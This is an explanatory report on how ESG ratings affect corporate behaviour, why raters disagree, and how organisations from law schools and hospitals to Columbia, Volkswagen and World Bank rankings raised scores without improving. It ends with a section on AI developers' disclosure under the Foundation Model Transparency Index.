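Companies respond more visibly when a rater rewards disclosure. Until April 2020, the data company Refinitiv gave companies half marks for items they did not report, and then it began giving them zero. About 86% of companies lost points, and the average score fell by 7.8 out of 100. Kiesel and Schnitzler followed 6,149 companies from 2018 to 2023. Among those that lost more than ten points, the share publishing a sustainability report rose from 40% before the change to more than 80% two years later. The share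 with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%.

These companies had started to disclose more before Refinitiv changed its method, so Kiesel and Schnitzler do not claim that the change caused the new reports. The companies that lost the most points also did not show a matching improvement in emissions. The clearest reductions in emissions relative to revenue came from heavy emitters, whose scores had tended to rise under the new method because they already reported a lot.

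Kim, Li and Wu's *Carbon Offsets* (2026) has better evidence that a downgrade can change what a company does about its emissions. It uses Sustainalytics' 2018 ratings overhaul, which moved the average company 20 percentiles within its industry's ranking. Companies that dropped in the ranking lost institutional and ESG investors and had lower returns within two quarters. Berg and colleagues, in contrast, found that only MSCI's ratings move ESG funds, but the Sustainalytics overhaul was unusually large and Kim and colleagues studied companies worldwide.

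Many of the downgraded companies bought carbon offsets, which are credits for emissions that someone else has avoided or removed. Cutting emissions in-house costs about forty times as much as the average offset, and 70% of the offsets that listed companies used cost less than $4 each. Where cutting emissions was expensive, the average downgraded company offset an extra 41% to 57% of its direct emissions, compared with companies that were not downgraded. Companies without board oversight of ESG matters also bought more offsets, but they did not become more likely to choose good ones.

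Other companies cut their own emissions, including those that could do so cheaply and heavy emitters in closely watched industries such as fossil fuels. But Kim and colleagues found that companies using low-quality offsets regained ratings and institutional investors much as companies that reduced their emissions did. A manager who wants only to repair the rating therefore has little reason to cut emissions if offsets are cheaper.

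Evidence from China is more favourable to ratings. *The carbon emission reduction effect of informal environmental regulations* (Li, Chen and Yang, 2025) studied listed companies from 2010 to 2022 and found that their carbon emissions relative to output fell after SynTao Green Finance began rating them. As with KLD's first ratings, the comparison is between being rated and not being rated. The effect was significant only in state-owned companies. This suggests that government pressure may matter more than investors, and some of the fall may reflect climate policy that reached state-owned companies first.

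*Environmental ratings and stock returns* (2026) reports that changes in carbon ratings predict changes in companies' future emissions. This is weaker evidence that ratings influence managers, because the same pattern would appear if analysts were good at spotting companies that were about to cut their emissions.

### Can expensive capital make polluters dirtier?

Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that even if investors succeed in raising heavy polluters' cost of capital, those firms may pollute more per unit of output. Cleaner production usually requires spending now for savings later, and expensive capital makes managers less willing to wait for those savings.

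In their model, a project that pays C next year, with payments growing at rate g, is worth C / (r − g), where r is the cost of capital. Suppose a company can choose between these two invented projects, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Project | Payment next year | Growth | Value at r = 6% | Value at r = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old plant | 6 | 0% | 100 | 85.7 |
| Build a cleaner one | 4 | 2% | 100 | 80 |

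At 6% the company is indifferent between them. At 7% it keeps the old plant.

Hartzmark and Shue tested the idea on companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2002 to 2020, measured in tons per million dollars of revenue. They call the fifth of companies with the highest emissions "brown" and the fifth with the lowest "green". The average brown company emitted 261 times as much as the average green one. When a brown company's estimated cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions increased by 6.2 tons. Financial distress was associated with an increase of roughly 40 to 75 tons. Green companies, which averaged about 5 tons, hardly responded.

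Investors might offer a company cheaper capital because it plans to cut its emissions, which would produce the same correlation. So Hartzmark and Shue repeated the test using the average cost of capital of the other companies in the industry, and found a similar result. They also used changes in investors' demand for dividends, since high demand makes capital cheaper for companies that pay large ones. In years of high demand, brown companies with high dividends cut their emissions by an extra 43 tons, or 2.6%.

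One reply is that these tests cover every change in the cost of capital, whereas a company has a reason to clean up if investors avoid it because it pollutes. Hartzmark and Shue accept this in principle but find that funds gave brown companies little reward for improving. Funds and raters favoured large percentage cuts, which are easiest for companies that emit almost nothing. The insurer Travelers emitted 33,477 tons in 2021, and Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. Martin Marietta could cut as many tons as Travelers emits by reducing its own emissions by less than 1%. Funds also held less of even the cleanest companies in dirty industries than those companies' market value would imply.

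Kim and colleagues provide a more direct reply, because the heavy emitters they studied cut emissions after a downgrade that had led investors to leave. The ratings compared companies within the same industry, so a cement maker could improve its rank without changing industries. If some of the reduction came from lower output, the finding would be compatible with Hartzmark and Shue's result, which concerns emissions per dollar of revenue.

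Investors who care only about total emissions can also accept the result and keep avoiding polluters. If green companies average 5 tons, brown ones average about 1,300, so an increase of 6.2 tons is roughly 0.5%. If the same rise in the cost of capital shrank a brown company's revenue by more than 0.5%, its total emissions would fall. Hartzmark and Shue agree that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would have this effect, but the economy would then have less cement or food, which green companies such as insurers do not produce.

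Ratings alone probably move the cost of capital too little for this dispute to matter much. If r − g is 4%, a lasting 2.37% fall in the share price is equivalent to raising the cost of capital by about 0.1 percentage points. By Hartzmark and Shue's estimate, that would add 0.6 tons of emissions per million dollars of revenue, about 0.05% of a typical brown company's emissions. The price effect was also measured over a period that ended in 2020, when ESG funds were growing quickly. Hartzmark and Shue quote the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who argued in 2024 that ESG had become much less popular since interest rates rose. If fewer investors now follow the ratings, a downgrade should lower a company's share price by less than it did then.

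## Why do raters of the same company disagree?

ESG raters disagree about the same company mainly because they measure the same things in different ways. They also assess different things and, to a small extent, weight them differently. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) found this in *Aggregate Confusion* by breaking down six raters' scores for 924 companies. Chatterji, Durand and colleagues (2016) had already shown in *Do ratings of firms converge?* that raters disagree about both what to measure and how to measure it. But they had only a small subset of the raters' indicators, so they could not work out how much each reason contributed.

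### How far apart the ratings are

Berg and colleagues obtained ratings and indicators from KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. They used data for 2014, the year in which the six raters had the most companies in common.

The average correlation between two ESG raters was 0.54, and pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Credit ratings have a correlation of 0.99. Credit raters all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and they work from accounts that follow mature standards. But each ESG rater decides for itself what good performance means. ESG raters agreed most about the environment (0.53), less about social matters (0.42) and least about governance (0.30).

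With correlations this low, a company in the top 10% of Sustainalytics' ratings could be below average for another rater. Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020), in a draft of *Aggregate Confusion*, also counted the companies that all six raters placed in their top or bottom fifth. A fifth of the 924-company sample is 184 companies, but only 15 were in every rater's top fifth, and 23 were in every rater's bottom fifth. If the raters had scored at random, the expected number in each group would be 924 × 0.2⁶, or about 0.06. The raters therefore agree more than chance would predict, but an investor who wanted only companies in every rater's top fifth would have had very few to choose from.

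### Sorting 709 indicators

The raters used 709 indicators between them, from 38 at Moody's to 282 at Refinitiv. Berg and colleagues sorted these into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety, creating a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator for the same attribute. Only ten categories had indicators from all six raters. Some raters had no indicator for taxes, for example.

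The researchers then averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score for every company. Raters often agreed even less on these scores than on their overall ratings. The average correlation between raters was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's tended to reach opposite conclusions.

Next, the researchers looked for the category weights that best reproduced each rater's published ratings. A simple weighted sum accounted for 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and 90% to 99% in the others'. The weights differed a great deal. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

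### Splitting a disagreement into three parts

If we know two raters' category scores and weights, we can divide the gap between their ratings into scope, measurement and weight divergence. Suppose two raters score the same company in standard deviations from the average, so 0 is average and 1 is well above average.

| Category | A's weight | A's score | B's weight | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
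| Emissions | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Labour practices | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Lobbying | not covered | – | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| **Rating** | | **0.80** | | **−0.55** |

The gap is 1.35. Only B covers lobbying, which takes 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40 off B's rating. This is scope divergence.

The raters also score emissions and labour practices differently. A might judge labour practices by staff turnover, for example, and B by the number of court cases. To isolate measurement divergence, we give both raters the same weights. Averaging their weights gives 0.45 for emissions and 0.35 for labour practices:

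(1.0 − 0) × 0.45 + (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.35 = 0.80

The remaining 0.15 is weight divergence, which arises mostly because A gives more weight than B does to emissions, where it scores the company highest. If A and B used the same weights for emissions and labour practices, their ratings would still be 1.20 apart.

Berg and colleagues did this for every company and every pair of raters, except that they estimated the shared weights from both raters' data instead of averaging them. If Δ is the gap between two ratings, the share due to measurement is

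Cov(Δ_measurement, Δ) ÷ Var(Δ)

and likewise for scope and weight. The three shares add up to 100%. A share can be negative if that part of the gap tends to offset the others.

### Measurement, scope and weight

On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. An August 2019 draft (Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, 2019) covered only five raters and gave different figures. MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely* reports the figures from that draft.

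| | Draft, 2019 | Published version, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 | 6 |
| Average correlation | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Measurement | 50.1% | 56% |
| Scope | 36.7% | 38% |
| Weight | 13.2% | 6% |

The additional rater, MSCI, agrees less with the others than most raters do, but its inclusion does not explain all the differences between the two versions. In the published results, the ten pairs without MSCI average 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weight, which is further from the draft's split than the average for all published pairs.

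MSCI also accounts for much of the 38% attributed to scope. It scores both how relevant an issue is to each company and how well the company manages it. No other rater has separate indicators for relevance, so Berg and colleagues count the relevance scores as a difference in scope, although they acknowledge that these scores essentially work as weights for each company.

The split also depends on how broad the categories are. If only identical indicators could share a category, the raters would have no categories in common and all the divergence would be due to scope. With a coarser list of 26 categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. With a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still played a minor role. The finding that weights matter little is therefore more secure than the exact split between scope and measurement.

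Two raters can score a company differently without disagreeing about any fact, for example if one looks at its low staff turnover and the other at its many labour lawsuits. Berg and colleagues count this as measurement divergence, so their conclusion that raters have "a fundamental disagreement about the underlying data" is too strong for some of that divergence. Public facts are a better test of whether raters disagree about data. Raters' scores for membership of the UN Global Compact, which anyone can look up, had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.59 for whether the same person is chief executive and chair of the board, which should be just as easy to establish. At least some of the divergence must therefore come from errors, outdated information or differences in how raters code a plain fact.

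### The rater effect

A company that gets a high score from a rater in one category is more likely to get high scores from that rater in others. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect. It resembles the halo effect in psychology, in which a good general impression of someone improves our opinion of their particular qualities.

To detect the rater effect, the researchers first accounted for which company was being scored and in which category. A company that manages water well may get a high water score from all six raters, which is not a rater effect. They then checked whether a given rater was consistently more generous or harsher towards that company than the other raters. This tendency explained a further 15% of the variation in category scores.

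Some of this could be chance. The comparison uses ten categories that all six raters cover, and even if a rater's ten scores were unrelated to each other, their average would rarely match another rater's exactly. Chance alone would produce roughly 5 of the 15 percentage points, unless the researchers adjusted for it.

The rest has several possible causes. Raters usually assign analysts to companies rather than categories, so an analyst who thinks well of a company may score it generously throughout. Some raters also refuse a good score on any question that a company leaves blank in their questionnaire, whatever its actual performance. A company that skips many questions will then score badly in many categories. Those scores would penalize poor disclosure, whatever the analyst's general impression of the company. Berg and colleagues could not tell which cause matters most.

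### Did KLD's scores track pollution?

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so even scores that agree need to be checked against what companies did. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) found that KLD's environmental concern ratings were fairly good summaries of past environmental performance.

A 2007 draft of the study (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel) compared KLD's ratings of 588 American companies from 1991 to 2003 with their TRI emissions and regulators' penalties. Companies for which KLD listed more concerns later had slightly more pollution and more violations. The strengths KLD listed, such as recycling or pollution prevention, did not accurately predict either.

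The draft also sets a standard for how well a rating should predict pollution. Pollution tends to be similar from one year to the next, so past emissions are already a good predictor of future ones. A rater that also examines a company's management and plans should predict better than past emissions alone. Otherwise its customers could do as well with free public data. The draft reports evidence that KLD did not make the best use of the data available.

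These results support one part of the earlier studies of KLD and pollution, because Chatterji and Toffel defined a poor rating mainly by concerns, the more informative half of KLD's data. The results cast doubt on the common academic practice of subtracting a company's concerns from its strengths, which mixes an informative count with one that predicted little. Berg and colleagues built their overall KLD score this way because KLD did not publish one, and this may partly explain why the score agreed so little with other ratings.

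Refinitiv had probably changed its method before 2020 as well. When Berg and colleagues repeated their analysis with data for 2017, their weighted sum reproduced MSCI's and Refinitiv's ratings less well than before, which they took as a sign that both had changed their methods. A company's score may therefore rise over several years without the rater thinking that the company has improved.

### What disagreement does to a company's incentives

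Berg and colleagues argue that conflicting ratings discourage companies from improving. A company that spends money to raise its score with one rater may gain nothing with another, and investors who see conflicting scores may not reward it. They did not test this, but a rough calculation shows how it could work.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, estimate that more than 60% of an ESG score is noise. They predicted each rater's scores from those of other raters, which should remove errors specific to one rater. The predicted scores were more than twice as strongly related to share returns as the original scores. Noisy scores would produce this result, because random error weakens the measured link between a score and anything else. But the method assumes that raters make independent mistakes, so if a polished company report leads all of them to rate the company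 too highly, their shared error is counted as signal.

Disagreement between raters does the most harm when investors look at only one of them. If 60% of the variation in scores is noise, an investor who sees a score 10 points above average should expect the company to be only about 4 points better than average. A company that really improves by 10 points therefore gets credit for 4. If the investor averages six raters with independent errors, the noise falls to a sixth, from 0.6 to 0.1, and the credit rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, or 8 points.

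*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* found that American ESG funds mostly looked at one rater, MSCI. This gives companies a clear target, but the target reflects MSCI's own choices and errors.

Disagreement also lets an ordinary company present itself as a leader without changing anything, because it can choose which rating to advertise. If six ratings follow a bell curve and each pair has a correlation of 0.54, a typical company's best rating will be about 0.86 standard deviations above average, which is higher than about 80% of companies on that rater's list.

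The weights can also discourage improvement. In 2014, Refinitiv gave an estimated weight of 0.107 to the quality of a company's reporting and 0.002 to its greenhouse gas emissions. Three raters had indicators for environmental fines, but their estimated weight was zero in all three ratings. These are statistical estimates, and one category's influence may be attributed to a related one, but they suggest that better reports could raise some ratings more than lower emissions could.

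### Should there be a single standard?

If disagreement weakens incentives, regulators could require all raters to measure the same things in the same way. Companies would know what to aim for and could no longer pick their most flattering grade. Some evidence suggests this would increase agreement. In their 2020 draft, Berg and colleagues built new ratings with the same scope and weights for every rater, and the correlations between raters rose.

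The same researchers nevertheless oppose a standard rating. In *The Signal in the Noise*, they and Jason Jay argue that it would make an imperfect measure permanent, make it easier for companies to manipulate their ratings and remove the reason to look for better measures. They give the example of a small town that runs entirely on a one-megawatt hydroelectric plant. A company builds a data centre nearby and buys all the plant's electricity, so the town has to switch to coal power. Under current accounting, the data centre has no emissions, although it caused all the new emissions. A standard rating based on this accounting would reward every company that did the same.

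They also argue that no single set of weights can represent everyone's values, and cite a paradox described by the Marquis de Condorcet in the 18th century. Suppose three investors rank climate, labour and corruption in order of importance:

- The first puts climate ahead of labour, and labour ahead of corruption.
- The second puts labour ahead of corruption, and corruption ahead of climate.
- The third puts corruption ahead of climate, and climate ahead of labour.

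Two of the three put climate ahead of labour, two put labour ahead of corruption, and two put corruption ahead of climate. Majority voting therefore produces no consistent order.

This is a good argument against prescribing weights, but weights account for only 6% of the divergence. The argument also applies to scope, since leaving an issue out is much like giving it no weight. It does not apply to measurement, the largest source of disagreement, because people who care about different issues can still agree on how to count a company's emissions or workplace injuries.

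The argument about manipulation does apply to measurement. If all raters use one standard, a company that finds a weakness in it can raise its rating with every rater, whereas with six different methods the same trick may work on only one. But different methods also weaken the reward for real improvement. Disagreement favours honest companies only if real improvements convince more raters than tricks do. A large cut in pollution might convince more, since it can show up in emissions data, regulators' records and press reports. But if most raters rely on what companies say about themselves, a well-written report could convince just as many. Neither side bases its case on a test of whether improvements or tricks convince more raters.

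*The Signal in the Noise* recommends standardising what companies disclose instead, and requiring raters to explain their methods and sort their indicators into common categories. Raters would then disagree only in their opinions, not about the facts. Florian Berg told MIT Sloan that when a company does not publish a figure, such as the number of women in management, raters look for substitutes, and different substitutes give different answers. Standard disclosure would remove that source of disagreement, but raters could still interpret the figures differently. The low agreement on who chairs the board suggests that even published facts do not always lead to the same score.

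## How do rated organisations raise their scores without improving?

Organisations have raised their scores without improving by collecting the easiest points, choosing easier clients, submitting wrong figures and pressuring the rater. The best-documented cases come from law schools, hospitals, universities and governments, where researchers and investigators could compare the scores with other records. Similar checks on ESG ratings are rarer.

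### What a point costs

A manager who wants the highest score for a fixed budget should start with whatever adds the most points per dollar. In the formula used earlier, a company that improves its mark on indicator i by Δmᵢ gains wᵢΔmᵢ points. If the improvement costs cᵢ, the manager compares

wᵢΔmᵢ ÷ cᵢ

across all the options and works down the list until the money runs out. Suppose a company has $150,000 to spend on its score in an invented 100-point rating.

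| Action | Cost | Points gained | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a climate policy | $20,000 | 4 | 20 |
| Publish a human rights policy | $30,000 | 3 | 10 |
| Write a fuller sustainability report | $100,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Cut emissions by 1% | $100,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The three documents use up the budget and add 12 points. The same money would cut emissions by 1.5% and add 1.2 points.

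The rater could give emissions more weight. But emissions would need 25 times their current weight for a 10% cut to earn as many points for the money as the climate policy, and the cut would then earn 200 points on a 100-point scale. It would be more practical to drop the documents from the score, or to give points only when there is evidence that the company follows them. An AI developer faces a similar choice if publishing a safety policy costs less than delaying a model.

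A company that has adopted every policy on the list has run out of cheap points there, and may then spend money on cutting emissions. But a manager who only needs a certain grade, such as the minimum that a fund accepts, can stop before then. Real improvements can also be cheap, such as replacing solder baths less often, and a manager looking for cheap points would choose those too if the rater counts emissions.

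### Working on what the rater counts

In the 2000s, the median admission test score of a law school's new students made up 12.5% of its overall score in the *U.S. News* ranking. Espeland and Sauder found in *Rankings and Reactivity* that schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some schools also admitted weaker applicants as part-time students, or took them as transfers in their second year, because the ranking counted only the test scores of full-time first-year students.

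Suppose a school has 199 first-year students, so the median score is that of the 100th student from the bottom. If the school moves the 20 lowest scorers to its part-time programme, 179 remain and the median rises to the score of the student who was 110th, although the school still teaches the same 199 people. *U.S. News* closed this loophole in 2009 by counting part-time students as well.

Almost all law schools broke their rank down into its parts, decided which parts they could most easily control, and set target test scores and grades for admissions. Some gave short-term jobs to their own unemployed graduates, who then counted as employed.

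The scholarships are harder to judge than the part-time places. A school that pays for better-qualified students does get them, so that part of its score is accurate. But the number of applicants with high scores is limited, so when one school enrolls more of them, other schools get fewer. Legal education as a whole does not improve, and students who need financial help get less of it. Espeland and Sauder relied heavily on interviews with people at the schools. Interviews are good evidence of what schools did and why, but they cannot show how much of any school's rise came from gaming.

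### Choosing whom to treat

New York began publishing the death rates of each hospital's heart bypass patients in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) explain in *Is More Information Better?* why surgeons might still avoid very sick patients. A doctor can see details that the statistical adjustment misses, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Surgeons also treat so few patients that two or three unlucky deaths can put them at the bottom of the list.

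These invented figures show how a hospital can lower its published death rate while more people die.

| Patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier, surgery (2% die) | 80 | 90 |
| Healthier, medicine only (2% die) | 10 | 0 |
| Sicker, surgery (10% die) | 20 | 10 |
| Sicker, medicine only (20% die) | 0 | 10 |
| **Deaths per 100 operations** | **3.6** | **2.8** |
| **Deaths among all 110 patients** | **3.8** | **4.8** |

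The hospital has replaced ten of its sicker surgical patients with ten healthier ones, who gain nothing from the operation.

Dranove and colleagues looked for this pattern in the records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill patients were by what hospitals had spent on them in the year before admission. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and hardly changed in the other states. Among all heart attack patients, it rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere. Hospitals can choose whom they operate on, but they have little choice about which heart attack patients they admit, because a heart attack is an emergency. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania were therefore operating on healthier patients, even though patients there had not become healthier in general.

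Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result, finding that deaths within a year of a bypass fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. But deaths among heart attack patients did not fall. Patients who had already been in hospital during the year before their heart attack did worse, with their rate of readmission for heart failure rising by about two percentage points from a base of 9.4%.

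Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. The survey's result supports the statistics, since a change in hospital spending could have other causes.

The report cards also did some good. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so they could not see whether hospitals later became better at surgery.

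### Sending in wrong figures

Columbia University rose from 18th place in the *U.S. News* ranking of national universities in 1988 to joint second in the 2022 edition. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, compared the figures behind this rise with other sources.

Class size counted for 8% of the ranking, and Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus listed the university's classes using its public course directory. He could not tell which graduate classes had undergraduates in them, so he calculated the share twice, first leaving out all the uncertain classes and then including them. This put the share between 62.7% and 66.9%, far below the reported figure.

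Columbia had also told *U.S. News* that it had 173 part-time teachers outside its medical faculty, but had told the federal government that it had 1,662. If each part-timer is counted as a third of a full-timer, as is customary, 96.5% of the faculty worked full time according to the first figure and 74.1% according to the second.

| Measure | Share of ranking | Reported to *U.S. News* | Thaddeus's figure | Columbia's later figure |
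|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 8% | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% | 57% |
| Faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most 96% | 95.3% |
| Faculty working full time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% | – |

The later figures come from Columbia University's *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022). The 57% figure is for autumn 2021 and the 82.5% figure is for earlier terms, so the gap between them does not measure the error exactly. Columbia admitted that it had misreported class sizes and degrees, and blamed "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies". That may be true, but Thaddeus found that every discrepancy he examined favoured Columbia, whereas random mistakes would have lowered some of the figures.

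*U.S. News* then dropped Columbia to 18th place, as The Hill's *The scandal facing college ranking lists, explained* reports. Columbia had declined to submit any data that year, so its new rank also depended on how *U.S. News* dealt with the gaps, and the 16-place fall can't be attributed to the wrong figures alone.

Students later sued, and the university agreed to a $9 million settlement that still needed a judge's approval, according to Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit over US News* (2025). Reuters reported that the settlement covered about 22,000 students, which works out at roughly $410 each before any legal fees. A university might still think a high rank worth the risk if it expected to pay this much only if caught.

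Thaddeus also shows that a measure can reward the wrong changes even when a university reports it accurately. He found 69 members of Columbia College's faculty without the highest degree in their field. Most were language lecturers or teachers in the School of the Arts, and one had won a Nobel Prize. Columbia could have truthfully reported that 100% of its faculty held the highest degree if it had replaced them all.

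### Writing more policies and reports

Large companies tend to get higher ESG scores, perhaps partly because they can afford to report more. Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2020), in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, studied ratings from Thomson Reuters, whose ESG business later became part of Refinitiv. They found that scores rose with a company's size, its resources for providing ESG data and the amount of data available about it. This correlation does not prove that longer reports raised the scores, since a large company might also manage pollution better because it can afford specialists. But longer reports probably did raise them, given the previous section's estimate that Refinitiv gave far more weight to the quality of reporting than to greenhouse gas emissions.

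Disclosing more does not raise a company's score with every rater. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that raters disagree more about companies that disclose more. Extra disclosure gives raters more to interpret, and some interpret it unfavourably.

Volkswagen scored highly despite serious hidden problems. In September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which lists the companies with the best sustainability scores in each industry, named it the leader among carmakers, with a score of 91 out of 100. RobecoSAM, the investment firm that produced the scores, relied largely on a questionnaire and company documents.

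On 18 September the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests with about 482,000 diesel cars. Software in the cars detected when they were being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The index removed Volkswagen the following month.

Regulators also missed the problem for years, even though they tested the cars themselves, because Volkswagen knew how the tests were run. Researchers discovered it by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The case shows that a rater can study a company's compliance and climate policies in detail and learn nothing about whether its engineers are breaking the law. But it is a single case, which people remember because the scandal followed the award so closely, and it does not show how often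 companies with high scores are hiding something.

### Pressure on the rater

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, using measures such as how many days it took to register one. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale investigated irregularities in the data. According to the Press Herald, it found that the office of the Bank's then president, Jim Yong Kim, and its then chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed staff to change China's figures. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital.

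niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes an account of what happened in the days before the 2018 edition came out. China was due to rank 85th. Officials first tried to raise it by other means, such as including data for Hong Kong. When that failed, staff changed the data on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing and paying taxes. The published report put China in 78th place, seven places higher, although Chinese law was the same as before.

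Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and kept her in her post. The dispute over who was responsible does not affect the correction to China's rank. The World Bank (2020) had announced corrections to the data before WilmerHale's investigation.

Rated organisations can also lose from such irregularities. NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report* lists Azerbaijan among the countries affected, because the ranking had left out its reforms. The economist Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had earlier expressed deep concern about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings. The World Bank ended the report in September 2021 (World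 Bank, 2021).

Yet the same ranking changed real policies. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that governments responded to being publicly ranked, some by reorganising their civil services. In an experiment, the ranking also affected how investors viewed a country. The study describes how India's government coordinated its ministries to improve its rank. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

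Part of a rise in a ranking can come from improving only what the rater measures. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking covered only Delhi and Mumbai in India, so a reform in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank. The Bank also asked experts how long a procedure should take by law. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared their answers with companies' survey responses and found that the legal times were a poor guide to companies' experience. A government can therefore shorten a procedure on paper and rise in the ranking without companies getting their permits any sooner.

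Doshi and colleagues' findings are compatible with WilmerHale's. Governments changed their laws because they cared about the ranking, and the same concern gave them a motive to complain to the Bank when the result disappointed them.

### When the rater does business with the company

Investors usually pay for ESG ratings, but many raters belong to groups that sell other services to the companies they rate. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, studied what happened when the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P each bought an ESG rater. After the purchase, companies that were already paying Moody's or S&P for credit ratings received higher ESG ratings relative to other companies. The increase was larger for companies that did more business with the agency.

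Li and colleagues found that the higher ratings were worse at predicting companies' later ESG news, which suggests that they reflected favouritism. If the new owners had simply known more about their clients than the ESG raters had before, the higher ratings should have predicted companies' later conduct better.

Ownership may have a similar effect. Tang, Yan and Yao, in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that companies received higher ratings when they shared large shareholders with the rater. A company can get a higher score this way without doing anything or even knowing about the connection, and an investor who compares it with another company will be misled. Experiments with pollution auditors suggest that changing who chooses and pays the inspector can reduce such bias.

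### Telling gaming from improvement

To tell whether a higher score reflects real improvement, researchers need a measure that the organisation had no chance or reason to manipulate. Dranove and colleagues used heart attack patients, because hospitals could not choose them. Thaddeus used figures Columbia had given the government and a course directory it had published for students. The engineers who exposed Volkswagen measured cars in conditions that the software did not identify as a test.

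Without such a measure, researchers can look at whether an organisation improved only on what the rater counts. If a law school's teaching and reputation are attracting stronger applicants, the scores of its part-time and transfer students should rise along with those of its full-time first-years. If only the full-time scores rise, the school has probably been moving lower-scoring students into the groups that the rater doesn't count.

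Another way to detect gaming is to check whether scores still predict real performance. Suppose differences in companies' real performance give their scores a variance of 60, and some companies then start gaming, which adds a variance of 20 unrelated to performance. A one-point difference in score, which used to predict a one-point difference in real performance, now predicts a difference of 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75 points. This check fails if every company games equally. If they all gain 12 points from new policies, the differences between their scores stay the same, and the only sign of gaming is that average scores have risen while average emissions have not fallen.

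A small real improvement can also be mistaken for gaming. About 16% of elderly heart attack patients had bypass surgery in 1994. If better surgery had saved one more life in every hundred operations, deaths among all heart attack patients would have fallen by only 0.16 percentage points. Dranove and colleagues estimated that these deaths rose by 0.45 points, with a standard error of 0.32, so their data cannot rule out a fall of that size. The shift towards healthier patients and the harm to sicker ones are therefore stronger evidence of gaming than overall deaths, because better surgery would not explain either.

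## Did AI developers disclose more after the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored them?

AI developers disclosed more in the second edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index than in the first, but only some maintained that level of disclosure. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, mainly because companies published new facts when the index's researchers asked for them. The average fell to about 41 in December 2025. About two-thirds of that fall came from changes to the set of companies covered, and the researchers had also rewritten most of the indicators.

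### How the index works

The index's first two editions used the same 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 32 concern the resources that go into a model, such as training data, electricity and the wages of the people who prepare the data. Another 33 concern the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks. The last 35 concern its use, such as what the developer forbids and how many people the model affects. A developer therefore gets as much credit for publishing its terms of service as for publishing data workers' wages.

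For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information on ten developers. Two researchers independently scored each developer on each indicator. They agreed 85% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The developers then had two weeks to contest their scores.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, kept the indicators and the standard for earning a point, but asked the companies to write the reports themselves. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) had shown what such a report could contain by combining the best examples from nine developers. Of the 19 companies the researchers approached, 14 agreed to write one. The researchers and companies discussed the draft scores by email and video call for several weeks, and each company approved its final report before publication.

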